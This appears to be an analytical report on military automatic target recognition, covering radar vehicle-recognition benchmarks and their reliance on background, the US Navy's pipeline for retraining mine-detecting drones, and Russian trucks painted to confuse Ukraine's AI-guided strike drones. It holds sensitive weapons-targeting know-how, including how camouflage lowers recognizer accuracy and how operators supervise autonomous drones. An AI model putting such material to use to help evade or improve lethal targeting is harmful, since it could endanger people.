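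Extended operating conditions introduce the differences that a recognizer would encounter in war. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, list turned turrets, changed fittings, partial concealment, differences between vehicles of one class, and other viewing angles. They also explain that the program avoided relying on stored examples because these cover only situations already recorded. MSTAR's software instead predicted how a vehicle would look in a supposed configuration and compared the prediction with the image. If the digital model is accurate, an analyst who learns of a new drum arrangement can update it without waiting for a flight over the tank.

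Researchers outside the program built many different tests from the public images. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) describes one in which the recognizer learns four classes and then classifies five other versions of the T-72. Every test image shows a T-72, so software that always answered "T-72" would score 100 percent. The test measures how often the recognizer fails on altered T-72s, but not how often it calls something else a T-72. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, concludes that the published methods cannot be compared directly because their test setups vary.

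### Accuracy on unchanged and changed tanks

Early results looked good. *Increasing the Discrimination of SAR Recognition Models* (Bhanu and Jones, 2001) describes software that used reference data from T-72 number 132 and one BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle. The software found the 38 brightest points in a new image, measured the distances between pairs of points, and picked the stored vehicle with the most similar pairs. Bhanu and Jones tested it on T-72s 812 and S7 and on two other BMP-2s. Choosing between the two types, it was right 95.2 percent of the time. Adding two more vehicle types to the library lowered this to 92.3 percent, and giving less weight to features that many vehicles share raised it to 94.2 percent. In their experiments, changed fittings were harder to handle than a turned turret, though the turret tests used the same physical tank for the reference data and the test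 images.

Worrell, Parker and Bryant describe Air Force research that also found that images of some vehicles varied so much within a class that recognition was difficult. Mixture templates, reference patterns that combine several signatures, improved the results.

*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* used neural networks to repeat an earlier researcher's experiment with ten classes, and measured accuracy separately for each pairing of training vehicle and test vehicle. The last column gives the accuracy of the paper's own network, trained only on images computed from digital models.

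| Class | Same vehicle in training and test | Different vehicle of the same class | Trained on computed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 | 93.4% | 71.6% | 77.2% |
| BMP-2 | 80.5% | 67.7% | 80.2% |

The network scored 96 percent when the T-72 numbered 812 was used for both training and testing, and about 72 percent when 812 was paired with either of the other two T-72s. The drums on 812 may explain part of this drop, but 812 is also a different physical vehicle, with its own dents and loosely mounted parts, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the drums. The network trained on computed images did better on changed vehicles than the one trained on real images of a single vehicle.

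The neural network had more opportunities for error than the 2001 software because it chose among ten classes rather than two or four. Its lower scores therefore don't show that it handled modified tanks worse. All of these scores also predate 2025 and are weak evidence of what a current system could achieve.

### Why a high score may not carry over to the battlefield

MSTAR contains many images but few vehicles. Eight of its ten classes, all except the T-72 and the BMP-2, consist of a single vehicle, so a recognizer trained on one of these classes may have learned to recognize only that vehicle. Tanks 812 and S7 supply 386 test images at 15 degrees, but these show the same two tanks from many directions, often less than two degrees apart. The images are good evidence of how well a recognizer handles those two tanks, but only weak evidence of how it would handle the thousands of others that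 armies have modified.

The tests also usually guarantee that each image shows a vehicle class in the software's library. Bhanu and Jones removed that guarantee by letting their software answer "unknown" and adding images of a BRDM-2, an armored scout car absent from the library. With a typical threshold, the software now correctly named only 143 of 197 T-72 images, or 73 percent, and called another 50 "unknown". It still misidentified 68 of the 246 BRDM-2 images, or 28 percent, as vehicles in the library.

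Recognizers can score well even without using the vehicle's part of the image. If the grass around the T-72 looks slightly different from the grass around the BMP-2, and the test images show the same two patches of grass, the software can use the grass to tell the vehicles apart. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a review of the evidence, reports that Schumacher and colleagues raised this problem in 2004 and 2005 and found that several methods owed their high scores to background that the training and test images shared.

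Later researchers measured the effect in different ways. Belloni and colleagues, as Shaya reports, blanked out the background in the test images, and a trained network's accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent. That drop probably overstates the problem, because some of it may have occurred only because the network had never seen a blank background. Geng and colleagues instead swapped in a different background, and accuracy fell to 50–60 percent. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, calculated how much each part of the image contributed to each answer. They traced the reliance on background to textures and brightness ratios that were similar in the training and test sets.

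Shaya avoided the weakness in the blanking test by training a separate network for each kind of input. A network trained only on a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground at the edge of each image still identified the vehicle correctly in 73.3 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A network trained only on a square around the vehicle scored 98.5 percent, compared with 99.1 percent for complete images. The vehicle therefore contains enough information for a high score, but a network can achieve most of that score without it.

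The background may also explain part of the 22-point drop between T-72s. Each tank probably stood on its own patch of ground, although the details of the collection are not public. If so, testing on a different tank also changed the background. Relying on the background can therefore inflate scores on unchanged vehicles and exaggerate the harm from modifications.

One way to separate the two effects is to remove the landscape. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* describes an experiment that placed 1.7-meter models of T-64 and T-72 tanks on a turntable and varied the gun, the turret and the depression angle. Good scores on images with hidden targets had raised the suspicion that existing data were biased. In this setup, a change in the image comes from the model or the viewing angle, although a scale model cannot reproduce every detail of a worn tank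 with improvised armor.

### Larger datasets and vehicles missing from the library

Flying a radar costs far more than taking photographs, which is probably why researchers were still using MSTAR after more than 20 years, according to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*. In 2025, a laboratory at China's National University of Defense Technology released a dataset that *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper introducing it, presents as a replacement for MSTAR. The dataset contains images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken in five kinds of surroundings at four depression angles. According to *SAR-GTR* (2025), which tests a new recognition method, it is about ten times the size of MSTAR and comes with seven official tests.

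Shaya ran the same background checks on both datasets:

| Test | Complete image | Background only | Square around the vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard conditions | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes in training and test | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes in the test | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In the last test, the network learned from vehicles on sandstone and bare soil and then had to recognize them at a factory, in a city and in woodland. Accuracy fell from 96.8 percent on the training scenes to 22.8 percent on the new ones. Removing the background raised accuracy by 8 points, so the unfamiliar surroundings were misleading the network. But background explains only part of the failure, since the network still got more than two thirds of the images wrong afterward. Some misleading background probably remained,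 because the square kept around the vehicle was 80 pixels on each side, while a typical vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45.

The official results for ordinary radar images on this test range from 12.9 to 33.6 percent, so Shaya's low score probably did not come from a badly trained network. SARATR-X, a more specialized model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, also scored low on the new scenes, at 16.8 percent. On MSTAR, it relied on the background even more than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs did, scoring 79.2 percent when the vehicle was missing.

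Changes in viewing angle also greatly reduced accuracy. Shaya trained each network on the same number of images and tested it at a depression angle absent from its training data. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent when it was 30 degrees away and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away. Training on more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same.

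The most important result for updates concerns an incomplete library. An air force might have radar images of every vehicle at a low angle, then begin flying steeper approaches and collect new images of most vehicles but not all. Shaya simulated this by including training images at the new angle for only 30 of the 40 vehicle types.

| Gap between old and new angle | Accuracy when no type had images at the new angle | Accuracy on the ten missing types when the other 30 had them |
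|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% |

The additional pictures made recognition of the missing types worse. Shaya attributes this to the network learning to associate the look of the new angle with the 30 types it has seen from that angle. At the 45-degree gap, it mislabeled 89.5 percent of the images of missing types as one of those 30. It recognized the 30 types fairly well, so an operator would have little reason to distrust it.

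A partial update can do harm in the same way if analysts obtain new pictures of some enemy vehicles but not others. The regression test after such an update needs to include the vehicles without new pictures, under the new conditions. That is difficult because the lack of such pictures caused the problem. Shaya suggests a precaution that does not need them. The aircraft's viewing angle is known, so the software can compare it with the angle of each candidate vehicle's nearest training image and send the case to an analyst if the gap is large.

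These experiments are only a limited guide to modified tanks. The ten missing types were absent at only one angle, while a newly designed vehicle would be absent at every angle. The official ATRNet-STAR tests vary the scene, the two viewing angles, and the radar's frequency band and polarization (the orientation of its waves), but not the vehicle's fittings. MSTAR is old and covers few vehicles, but it remains useful because it includes vehicles with different fittings, which the official tests of its intended replacement do not compare.

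### Attempts to build a recognizer that adapts

In August 2003, the Air Force Research Laboratory turned the T-72 images into AdaptSAPS, a test of how well recognition software adapts. The software starts with 72 images of tank 132 and 72 of empty ground. It then goes through "missions" of 120 images each, most of them with other T-72s or other vehicles as targets. For every image, the software estimates the probability that a target is present. The test program then gives the right answer, as an analyst might after studying the image, and the software can adjust before the next one.

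The score combines two qualities:

score = (E + 1 − D) / 2, where lower is better.

D measures how well the software separates targets from other objects, and E measures how far its stated probabilities differ from the actual share of targets. Software that assigns a probability of 90 percent but is right half the time therefore loses points, even if it ranks the images well. Wise and colleagues proposed scoring each quarter of a mission separately to show whether the software was improving.

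The test makes adaptation easier than it would be in war. Its simulated analyst never makes a mistake, as the paper acknowledges, and points out even the tanks that the software missed, which real analysts may never notice. The test also counts images rather than days, so it leaves out the time an analyst needs to find the right answer.

DARPA later paid for a system intended to learn new targets quickly, under a program called TRACE (Target Recognition and Adaption in Contested Environments). SAM Daily's *Target Recognition and Adaption in Contested Environments* (2014) reports that the call for proposals was open by December 2014, with responses due the following month. DARPA explained that, besides the problems of decoys and false alarms, pilots had to fly close enough to a movable target to confirm it by eye, which exposed them to air defenses. Radar could image the target from a safer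 distance, DARPA said, but the existing recognition software needed too much computing power for an aircraft, so forces either sent the images to a ground station or ran a much weaker version of the software on board.

In July 2015 the Air Force awarded a $6 million TRACE contract to Deep Learning Analytics, a Virginia company. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA TRACE program using advanced algorithms, embedded computing for radar target recognition* (2015) lists three goals: recognition on aircraft with little electrical power, few false alarms in complex surroundings, and rapid learning of new targets from a few measured images. Learning from few images would make updates faster, but distributing them to recognizers on board aircraft is harder than updating one at a single ground station.

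General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Deep Learning Analytics Develops DARPA Deep Machine Learning Prototype* (2016) reports that the company had a prototype by May 2016, nine months into a 40-month contract. General Dynamics bought the company in March 2019, a few months after the contract was due to end. DARPA now lists TRACE as complete but gives no results, so the public record does not show how many images the system needed to learn a new target or how often decoys fooled it.

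## The US Navy's mine-recognition project, AMMO

Unlike DARPA with its radar recognizer, the US Navy and its contractors have published figures for how quickly they can teach a recognizer new sea mines. The figures come from Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), a set of software tools for retraining the recognizers used by the Navy's underwater drones and sending the new versions back to the drones. Officials and vendors say an update that used to take six months now takes days, but their figures don't agree, and none measures how well an updated recognizer finds mines.

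### How an underwater drone searches for mines

An underwater drone usually searches by traveling in parallel lines a few meters above the seabed. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, and light rarely carries more than a few tens of meters, so the drone relies mainly on side-scan sonar, which sends short pulses of sound to the left and right and records the echoes. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 meters per second, so an echo that returns after 40 milliseconds comes from an object 30 meters away. Each pulse adds one line to the sonar image as the drone moves forward.

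The radar formula for range resolution, ΔR = c/(2B), also applies to sonar. Because sound in water travels about 200,000 times slower than radio waves, a sonar with a bandwidth of only 30 kilohertz can resolve details of 2.5 centimeters.

A mine lying on the bottom appears as a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it. If the sonar is at height H above the seabed and the mine has height h and lies at horizontal distance R, the shadow has length

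L = h·R / (H − h).

When the sonar is 5 meters above the seabed, a mine half a meter high and 30 meters away casts a shadow 3.3 meters long. The shadow often shows the object's shape better than the echo does, so a recognizer searches for both together.

The drone or a second vehicle can then go closer and photograph suspicious objects, if the water is clear enough. Officials told Bloomberg in 2024 that sailors review the images before the Navy declares a shipping zone clear. Much of the work is telling explosives from harmless objects such as fish traps. Recognition software now does most of the first search through the footage, which sailors used to do.

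### Why a new seabed or a new mine causes errors

On smooth sand, a mine may be the only object with a sharp shadow. On a rocky bottom, hundreds of stones cast shadows of similar size, and a recognizer trained on sandy bottoms may flag many of them. Ripples in the sand can break up a mine's shadow and cause a miss. A mine may also sink into soft mud. If only 20 centimeters of the example mine remain above the mud, its shadow shrinks from 3.3 meters to 1.25 meters.

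*Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a Navy SBIR call for research proposals, acknowledges the problem. Developers had built the existing recognizers for uniform seabeds with little marine life, and in coastal waters the software could not reliably tell targets from clutter caused by sea creatures. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use, gave Bloomberg the example of moving drones from Hawaii to the Red Sea, where the seabed looks different.

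A new mine design changes the target itself. A cylindrical mine seen from the side produces a straight bright line and a roughly rectangular shadow. A mine shaped like a flattened cone produces a smaller, curved echo and looks much the same from every direction. A recognizer trained only on cylinders may miss the cone or classify it as a rock.

The danger is greatest when nobody knows that accuracy has fallen. Suppose there are N mines in a channel and each search finds a given mine with probability p. After n independent searches, the expected number of mines left unfound is

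N·(1 − p)^n.

In an invented example with 50 mines, where each search has a probability p = 0.9 of finding each mine, two searches leave half a mine on average. If an unfamiliar design lowers p to 0.3, they leave between 24 and 25. A commander who still assumes 0.9 will open the channel. The true number may be higher, because the searches are not independent. A recognizer that misses a mine because it never learned the shape will probably miss it on the second search too. A camera, or a sailor looking at the full sonar record, offers a better second check than the same software.

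### Six months for an update

Under the older process, operators of the Lionfish, one of the Navy's underwater drones, pulled out its software and mailed it to engineers, who worked on it and sent it back six months later. Taylor (2024) reports this account from DIU's director, Doug Beck, in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*.

Crews had to take a drone out of the sea to load a new recognizer, because a submerged drone has only a slow acoustic link, so more drones meant more work. The Navy had received more than 90 drones of another model, the MK 18 Mod 2, by the time it completed its program for that model, according to GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*.

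The Navy also had no good way to tell when a recognizer needed an update. Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, a case study by AMMO's lead contractor, reports that the fleet could not monitor its deployed recognizers at scale. A recognizer could therefore have been failing for a long time before the six months began. During that time, the crews' main protection was to keep examining the sonar images themselves.

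### The pipeline and its five vendors

On May 31, 2022, DIU published its call for machine learning operations tools, which manage models after their first training, according to Fiddler AI, one of the vendors. DIU helped the Navy choose among 30 proposals. Five companies received prototype agreements that fall, and each had deployed its part by April 2024, according to Verdict (2024). Their contracts had a combined ceiling of $7.5 million.

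Developers other than the five companies design the recognizers. They include Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to ExecutiveBiz, a trade site that relayed DIU's June 2024 announcement. The tools are meant to relieve these teams of the supporting work around the model.

| Vendor | Part in the pipeline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Domino Data Lab | Cloud platform where teams train, manage and export models; connects the other tools | Vendor's description |
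| Fiddler AI | Monitoring of data and results; explanations of wrong answers | Vendor's description |
| Latent AI | Adapting models to the drone's computer; remote updates | Vendor's description |
| Weights & Biases | Probably records of data and training runs | Inferred from its main product |
| Arize AI | Probably monitoring and diagnosis of errors | Inferred from its main product |

The announcements name Arize AI and Fiddler AI but don't describe their roles. Because the two companies sell similar products, it is unclear how they divide the work.

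**Monitoring** starts with the images a drone brings back. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* describes software that compares these images with the training data and alerts developers to differences. A neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers, and similar images have similar lists. Fiddler's software reduces each list to a point on a flat map. If the images from a new harbor form a cluster far from the training images, developers can open that cluster and inspect the images. The software also helps them investigate individual mistakes, which Fiddler illustrates with sonar images of planes that a model misclassified as ships.

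This method is better at detecting a new seabed than a new mine. A new seabed changes nearly every image, while a new mine might appear in 20 images out of 100,000 and hardly alter the overall pattern. The map also only shows that the data has changed. Someone still has to look at the images to find out whether the recognizer's answers were wrong.

**Tracking** means recording which images, labels and settings produced each version of a recognizer. If version 12 misses mines that version 11 found, the developers can see what changed and return to version 11. Without such records, three separate teams would struggle to establish which model a given drone was carrying. The Reuters report *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) describes the Navy using the platform to compare how recognizers perform in the field and to send out corrections.

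Retraining takes place on Domino's platform in a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work. The platform ran at the Pentagon's Impact Level 5, which permits sensitive data but not secret data. According to Domino Data Lab's *Domino Secures APFIT Award for Advanced AI Amid DoD’s Renewed Urgency* (2025), the company expected to operate soon at Level 6, which permits data up to secret, but was still seeking a facility clearance. Until then, the Navy would have had to handle any secret mine images outside the platform. Images of the newest enemy mines are the most likely to be secret.

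**Compression** fits the retrained model to the drone's small computer and battery. A common method stores each of the model's parameters with fewer bits. A hypothetical model with 100 million parameters takes up 400 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter and 100 at 8 bits. Over a radio link that carries one megabit per second, the larger file takes 53 minutes to send and the smaller one 13. Rounding the parameters can change the model's answer when two classes have nearly equal scores, so testers need to check the compressed version as well as the original. Latent AI claims its software made the recognizers four times faster and cut power use by 20 percent, but it doesn't report accuracy before and after compression.

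The Navy no longer has to take the drone out of the water to deploy a new recognition model. Nick Ksiazek, the Marine Corps major who led the project at DIU, told Bloomberg that the Navy sends the new model by remote link when the drone surfaces. Domino says the project also separated software updates from hardware updates, so a new model does not have to wait for the drone's next overhaul.

### The fall 2023 exercise

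The main public evidence that the whole pipeline worked comes from an Integrated Battle Problem, one of a series of exercises in which the Navy tests new equipment with the fleet. In a statement from DIU's announcement, quoted by ExecutiveBiz, Commander Eli Ford of the Navy office responsible for the drones said the participants collected sensor data, trained new models for an "expanded threat environment" and sent the updated models back to the operator. DIU reported that the pipeline cut the time to update the drones' models by 97 percent.

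Ford's phrase suggests that the new models had to recognize more kinds of target than the old ones. He did not say whether the added targets were real mines, replicas or other objects, how many there were, or how many images the developers had of each. Without those details, it is impossible to tell whether the exercise resembled encountering an unknown mine or adding a familiar one from an existing collection.

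The published accounts also contain no detection rate for the new targets, no false-alarm rate, and no comparison between the old and new models on the old targets. They don't describe the test a model had to pass before it went back to a drone. Commodore Shaun Lieb, whose task force worked with the project, said in a statement reproduced by Latent AI that the Navy could update its models quickly while "remaining confident in their performance", but he gave no numbers. The Navy may well have them and be withholding them, since an adversary could use detection rates to choose which mines to lay.

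The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) does sometimes publish accuracy requirements, though. In a separate call for systems that find mines on the seabed, it asked for a probability of classification of preferably at least 60 percent and a false-alarm probability of at most 40 percent. If the second figure applies to each harmless object, a system that just met both requirements would find 6 of 10 mines and flag 40 of 100 harmless objects. These figures don't measure AMMO's performance, but they show that a developer can publish such a requirement without naming a specific mine.

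Campbell told Bloomberg that the recognition software had halved the time needed to search the seabed for mines, and that missions were two days shorter and needed 10 fewer sailors. But a recognizer that sends fewer images for review saves time even if some of the images it leaves out show mines. Shorter missions are an improvement only if the share of mines found did not fall, and DIU did not publish that share.

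### What the speed figures cover

AMMO's backers have described the gain in several ways. In the table, six months equals 182.5 days, and calculated values have the mark "calc."

| Who made the claim | Step | Before | After | Reduction (calc. unless quoted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIU, relayed by ExecutiveBiz | Updating deployed models | 6 months | 5.5 days (calc.) | 97%, quoted |
| Ksiazek of DIU, in Bloomberg | Deployment | 6 months | Under 7 days | Over 96% |
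| Vendor: Domino, June 2024 | Deployment | 6 months | 2 weeks | 92% |
| Vendor: Domino, June 2024 | Retraining | 12 months | 2 weeks | 96% |
| Vendor: Domino, later case study | Deployment | 6 months | 6 days | 97% |
| Vendor: Domino, later case study | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days | 98% |
| Vendor: Latent AI | Model update | 6 months | 10 days (calc.) | 94%, from "18x" |

The six-month starting point for DIU's figure comes from Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*, which describes a fall "from six months to a few days". Latent AI's page gives both the 18-fold and 97 percent reductions. They cannot both describe the same update, because a 97 percent cut is a 33-fold reduction.

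Domino's two versions are harder to reconcile. In its June 2024 press release, Domino Data Lab (2024) gave two weeks for each step. The later case study describes the same work in nearly the same words but gives six days. The process may have improved, but Domino does not explain the change. The case study is also not a careful record, since it attributes to Commander Ford a remark that the press release attributed to Beck.

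It is also unclear whether "an update" includes retraining. Domino lists retraining and deployment separately. If deployment follows retraining, the old process took 18 months and the new one takes four weeks by the first version or 12 days by the second. Fiddler AI and Latent AI apply the 97 percent figure to retraining and deployment together. Beck's description of the Lionfish supports their reading, because his six months included the engineers' work on the software. Ksiazek spoke only of deployment. A range of one to four weeks for both steps fits all the claims, which would still be a large improvement.

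The baseline may also exaggerate the improvement. Stone and Latent AI both write that the old process could take "up to" six months, so that figure is the slow end of a range. The new figure comes from an exercise that the teams could prepare for, presumably with the vendors' staff on hand.

None of the figures clearly includes the time needed to notice a new mine, obtain images of it and label them. If those steps take 50 days, cutting retraining and deployment from 182 days to 6 reduces the full update time from 232 days to 56, a cut of 76 percent instead of 97. Any further reduction would have to come almost entirely from those 50 days.

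Images are harder to get at sea than on land. Photographs of a repainted truck may appear online the same day, but a mine on the seabed is out of sight until a drone or diver comes close. To get images, the Navy can seize mines before an enemy lays them, recover one that has failed to explode, or place replicas on a similar seabed and scan them from many directions. Each can take longer than six days. Images of a new seabed are easier to get, because a drone can record hundreds on its first mission, before it finds any mines.

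### Contracts and the Strait of Hormuz

After the prototype, the Navy decided to continue with Domino without a competition. *Notice of intent to sole source award to Domino Data Lab Inc*, published in November 2024 by NIWC Pacific, a Navy technical center in San Diego, invoked a legal exception for cases where only one supplier can meet the need. Domino was to install and configure the AMMO tools in government cloud systems. The resulting one-year contract was worth $16,536,422, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DoD WHS inks $17M Software Licenses and Integration Services contract*.

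Domino publicized the award in April 2025. It was funded through APFIT, a Pentagon program for buying new technology quickly, and made Domino the prime contractor over the four other vendors. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* reported that the project's scope was expanding beyond mines. Campbell had told Bloomberg in 2024 that the Navy was exploring how the technology could identify enemy ships, planes and other threats. Much of the pipeline would carry over, since tracking and deployment tools work the same way for any model, but new targets would require new data and tests.

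The Navy awarded a larger contract in 2026, this time through open competition. The Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026), a daily list from the renamed Department of Defense, includes a 12-month contract with Domino for $16,596,632. Four further one-year options could raise the total to about $99.7 million and extend the work to April 2031. The "up to $100 million" reported in the press is about six times what the government has committed so far.

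The official notice describes the purchase only as machine-learning software for systems across the department and does not mention AMMO, mines or the Strait of Hormuz. That connection comes from Stone, who reported on May 1, 2026, that the contract expands Domino's role in AMMO. By then, the US and Iran had reached a tenuous ceasefire after several weeks of war, and President Trump had said that the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the strait. A Navy spokesman could not immediately comment to Reuters.

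Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Stone that if drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic had to find Iranian mines in the strait, the Navy "could be ready in a week rather than a year". This is a vendor's hypothetical, not something the Navy has done. It is also a demanding case, because both the mines and the seabed change. A week is plausible if the Navy already has labeled sonar images of Iranian mines, preferably on a similar seabed. Otherwise, collecting the images would add to that time.

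The Navy has ordered more Lionfish drones, citing a growing need for mine detection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify*. Neither that order nor the Domino contract shows that a recognizer updated through AMMO has found a mine in the strait. But Stone reported that clearing the mines could take months, so even an update that arrived several weeks late could help with much of the search. Crews would then have to decide whether to use the new version to recheck areas they had already searched.

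## Repainted Russian trucks and Ukraine's AI-guided drones

When Russian crews painted supply trucks black and white in late May 2026, pictures spread online within days, so Ukrainian developers could start collecting examples much sooner than the US Navy can with a new mine. Neither side has published how much the paint reduced recognition or how long retraining took.

### Strikes on the supply roads

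The paint appeared during a Ukrainian drone campaign against Russian supply vehicles far behind the front. In *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, Altman (2026) interviewed an officer of the First Corps Azov, the National Guard formation that developed the tactics. The corps tested modified drones in early winter and first used them in combat in January or February 2026. The officer said Russian supplies travel in backpacks and cars near the front, but in trucks, long-haul trailers and trains farther back, where a single hit destroys more. A car might carry 40 liters of fuel, while a tanker carries several tons. Russia also cannot guard every road out to 300 kilometers as densely as it guards the first 50.

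Several units each take a section of road and send drones to hunt along it, and intelligence staff tell the crews which vehicles and cargoes have priority. Strikes at these distances quadrupled between February and May, according to Lrytas, and the open-source group Tochnyi identified 130 strikes on supply vehicles in May. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defense source who said Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet drones against targets inside Russia in the three months to early September. That is about 110 a day, and most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The source did not say how many Hornets hit anything.

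### The Hornet and its operator

The Hornet is a fixed-wing attack drone made of polystyrene that reportedly costs $6,000. Its maker, the US company Perennial Autonomy, doesn't publish its specifications, so Militarnyi's *American Hornet* relied on Russian studies of wreckage and on press reports. The Azov officer put the basic model's range at 50 kilometers. Ukrainian units change the engine and add Starlink or other communication links, extending the range to as much as 250 kilometers. According to Forces News, a camera under the drone films the ground, and software compares the view with stored maps to navigate without satellites.

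The software also helps to find targets and steers the drone in its final approach. Paint matters mainly during the search. According to VPK.name, a Russian military-industry site that retells a British report, once the operator of an AI-equipped Ukrainian drone marks a target, the onboard computer stores the target's outline, color and texture and looks for the same features in every new frame. It continues to do this if jamming cuts the radio link. Because the stored features come from the marked truck, the computer doesn't need earlier examples of striped trucks. Bold stripes may make the truck easier to follow.

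Accounts of the operator's role during the search differ. RFE/RL describes a "choose-and-forget" sequence, in which an operator selects an object that the software may have flagged and the drone attacks it. One person could supervise several drones this way. The Azov officer said the software can also recognize a type of target and attack it without an operator, but that his unit's policy requires a person to make the decision. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology program, said that a human always authorizes the strike.

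The manufacturer's position is less clear. A source close to Perennial Autonomy told Janes (2026) that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection, but the source was discussing the Bumblebee, another of its drones. A Janes reference work that Rozouvan cites says the Hornet can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Perennial Autonomy declined to comment when France 24 asked about the Hornet's piloting system, according to *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, Modern Ghana's reprint of the broadcaster's report. Most plausibly, the Hornet can attack without approval but Ukrainian policy forbids it. Outsiders cannot check how crews apply that policy.

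### Stripes, swirls and orange trucks

According to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported the first striped truck, a KamAZ, on May 30. A day later, a Russian military blogger posted a picture of another and called the paint an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), also a reprint from France 24, adds that a Russian blogger identified the drone as the Hornet.

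By June 1, KamAZ and Ural trucks had appeared in two patterns, which Newdick (2026) describes in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*. One had broadly straight stripes and the other had swirling, leaf-like shapes, and both covered even the wheels and tires. Different workshops were probably trying different ideas at about the same time. RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might be a further Russian adaptation, since they appeared in later pictures, but only two days separate the report of the first striped truck from Newdick's article. Russian crews could hardly have learned in that time that Ukraine had adapted to the stripes.

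In August, Russian forces began painting military trucks orange instead of blue, according to Petro Andriushchenko, who heads a Ukrainian center that studies the occupation. In *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet TSN, he said he did not know whether they wanted to confuse drones or had run out of blue paint. *Россияне начали красить военные машины в другой цвет*, from the Ukrainian outlet OBOZ.UA, points out that road-building vehicles, tankers and municipal trucks often have these colors. A drone operator must spend time checking that the truck is military, or may let it pass.

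If disguise was the purpose, orange paint is a harder problem than stripes, because it makes an army truck look like a civilian one, which may be well represented in the recognizer's training data. A striped truck looks unlike anything in that data. Orange paint can fool a person too. More training pictures help only if the army truck still looks different from a road-repair truck of the same model. Otherwise the crew needs other information, such as where the truck loaded its cargo.

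### Why experts disagree about the stripes

De Cubber, the Belgian robotics expert, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from the drone's database would "certainly have an effect" on detection. Humphreys, the aerospace engineer in Texas, expects the same because the paint creates a distribution shift. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from Humphreys' UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, calls the underlying weakness brittleness, meaning that a recognizer may depend on a few very specific features. According to Fast Company (2026), the drone could fly past a truck if the paint lowers the model's confidence below a set threshold.

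Ukrainian officers dismissed the paint. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, said on June 3 that it would not prevent his forces from burning the trucks. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes him without figures, and a commander has reason to say this whether or not it is true. Doubt from the Russian side is more convincing. One of the bloggers who reported the paint thought it unlikely to affect modern AI, though he added that only combat could confirm this.

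UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* reports an objection from some Ukrainian analysts alongside the views of De Cubber and Humphreys. The analysts say the British navy developed such patterns in the First World War to mislead people using optical rangefinders, so the idea makes little sense against software that works on other principles. Their objection shows only that the original reason for the patterns no longer applies. Stripes could still make a recognizer less accurate simply because its training pictures contained none.

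Thermal cameras are a better reason to doubt that the paint works. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and that the paint offers very little protection if the thermal camera does most of the detecting. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense institute, wanted to know how the drone combines the two cameras and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature. It is not clear from the public reports which camera the Hornet's recognizer relies on.

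The other objection is that a striped truck stands out to a person. Newdick therefore thinks the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. Whether that applies depends on how closely the operator watches the video. Suppose the software notices a truck with probability d and an operator watching the live picture notices it with probability h. If their errors are independent, at least one of them notices it with probability

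1 − (1 − d)(1 − h).

If one operator supervises several drones and looks only when the software flags something, the probability is just d, even if the operator approves every correct flag. The table uses invented values.

| | Plain truck | Striped truck |
|---|---|---|
| Software notices it (d) | 80% | 40% |
| Watching operator notices it (h) | 70% | 90% |
| Result with one operator watching each drone | 94% | 94% |
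| Result with one operator who waits for flags from several drones | 80% | 40% |

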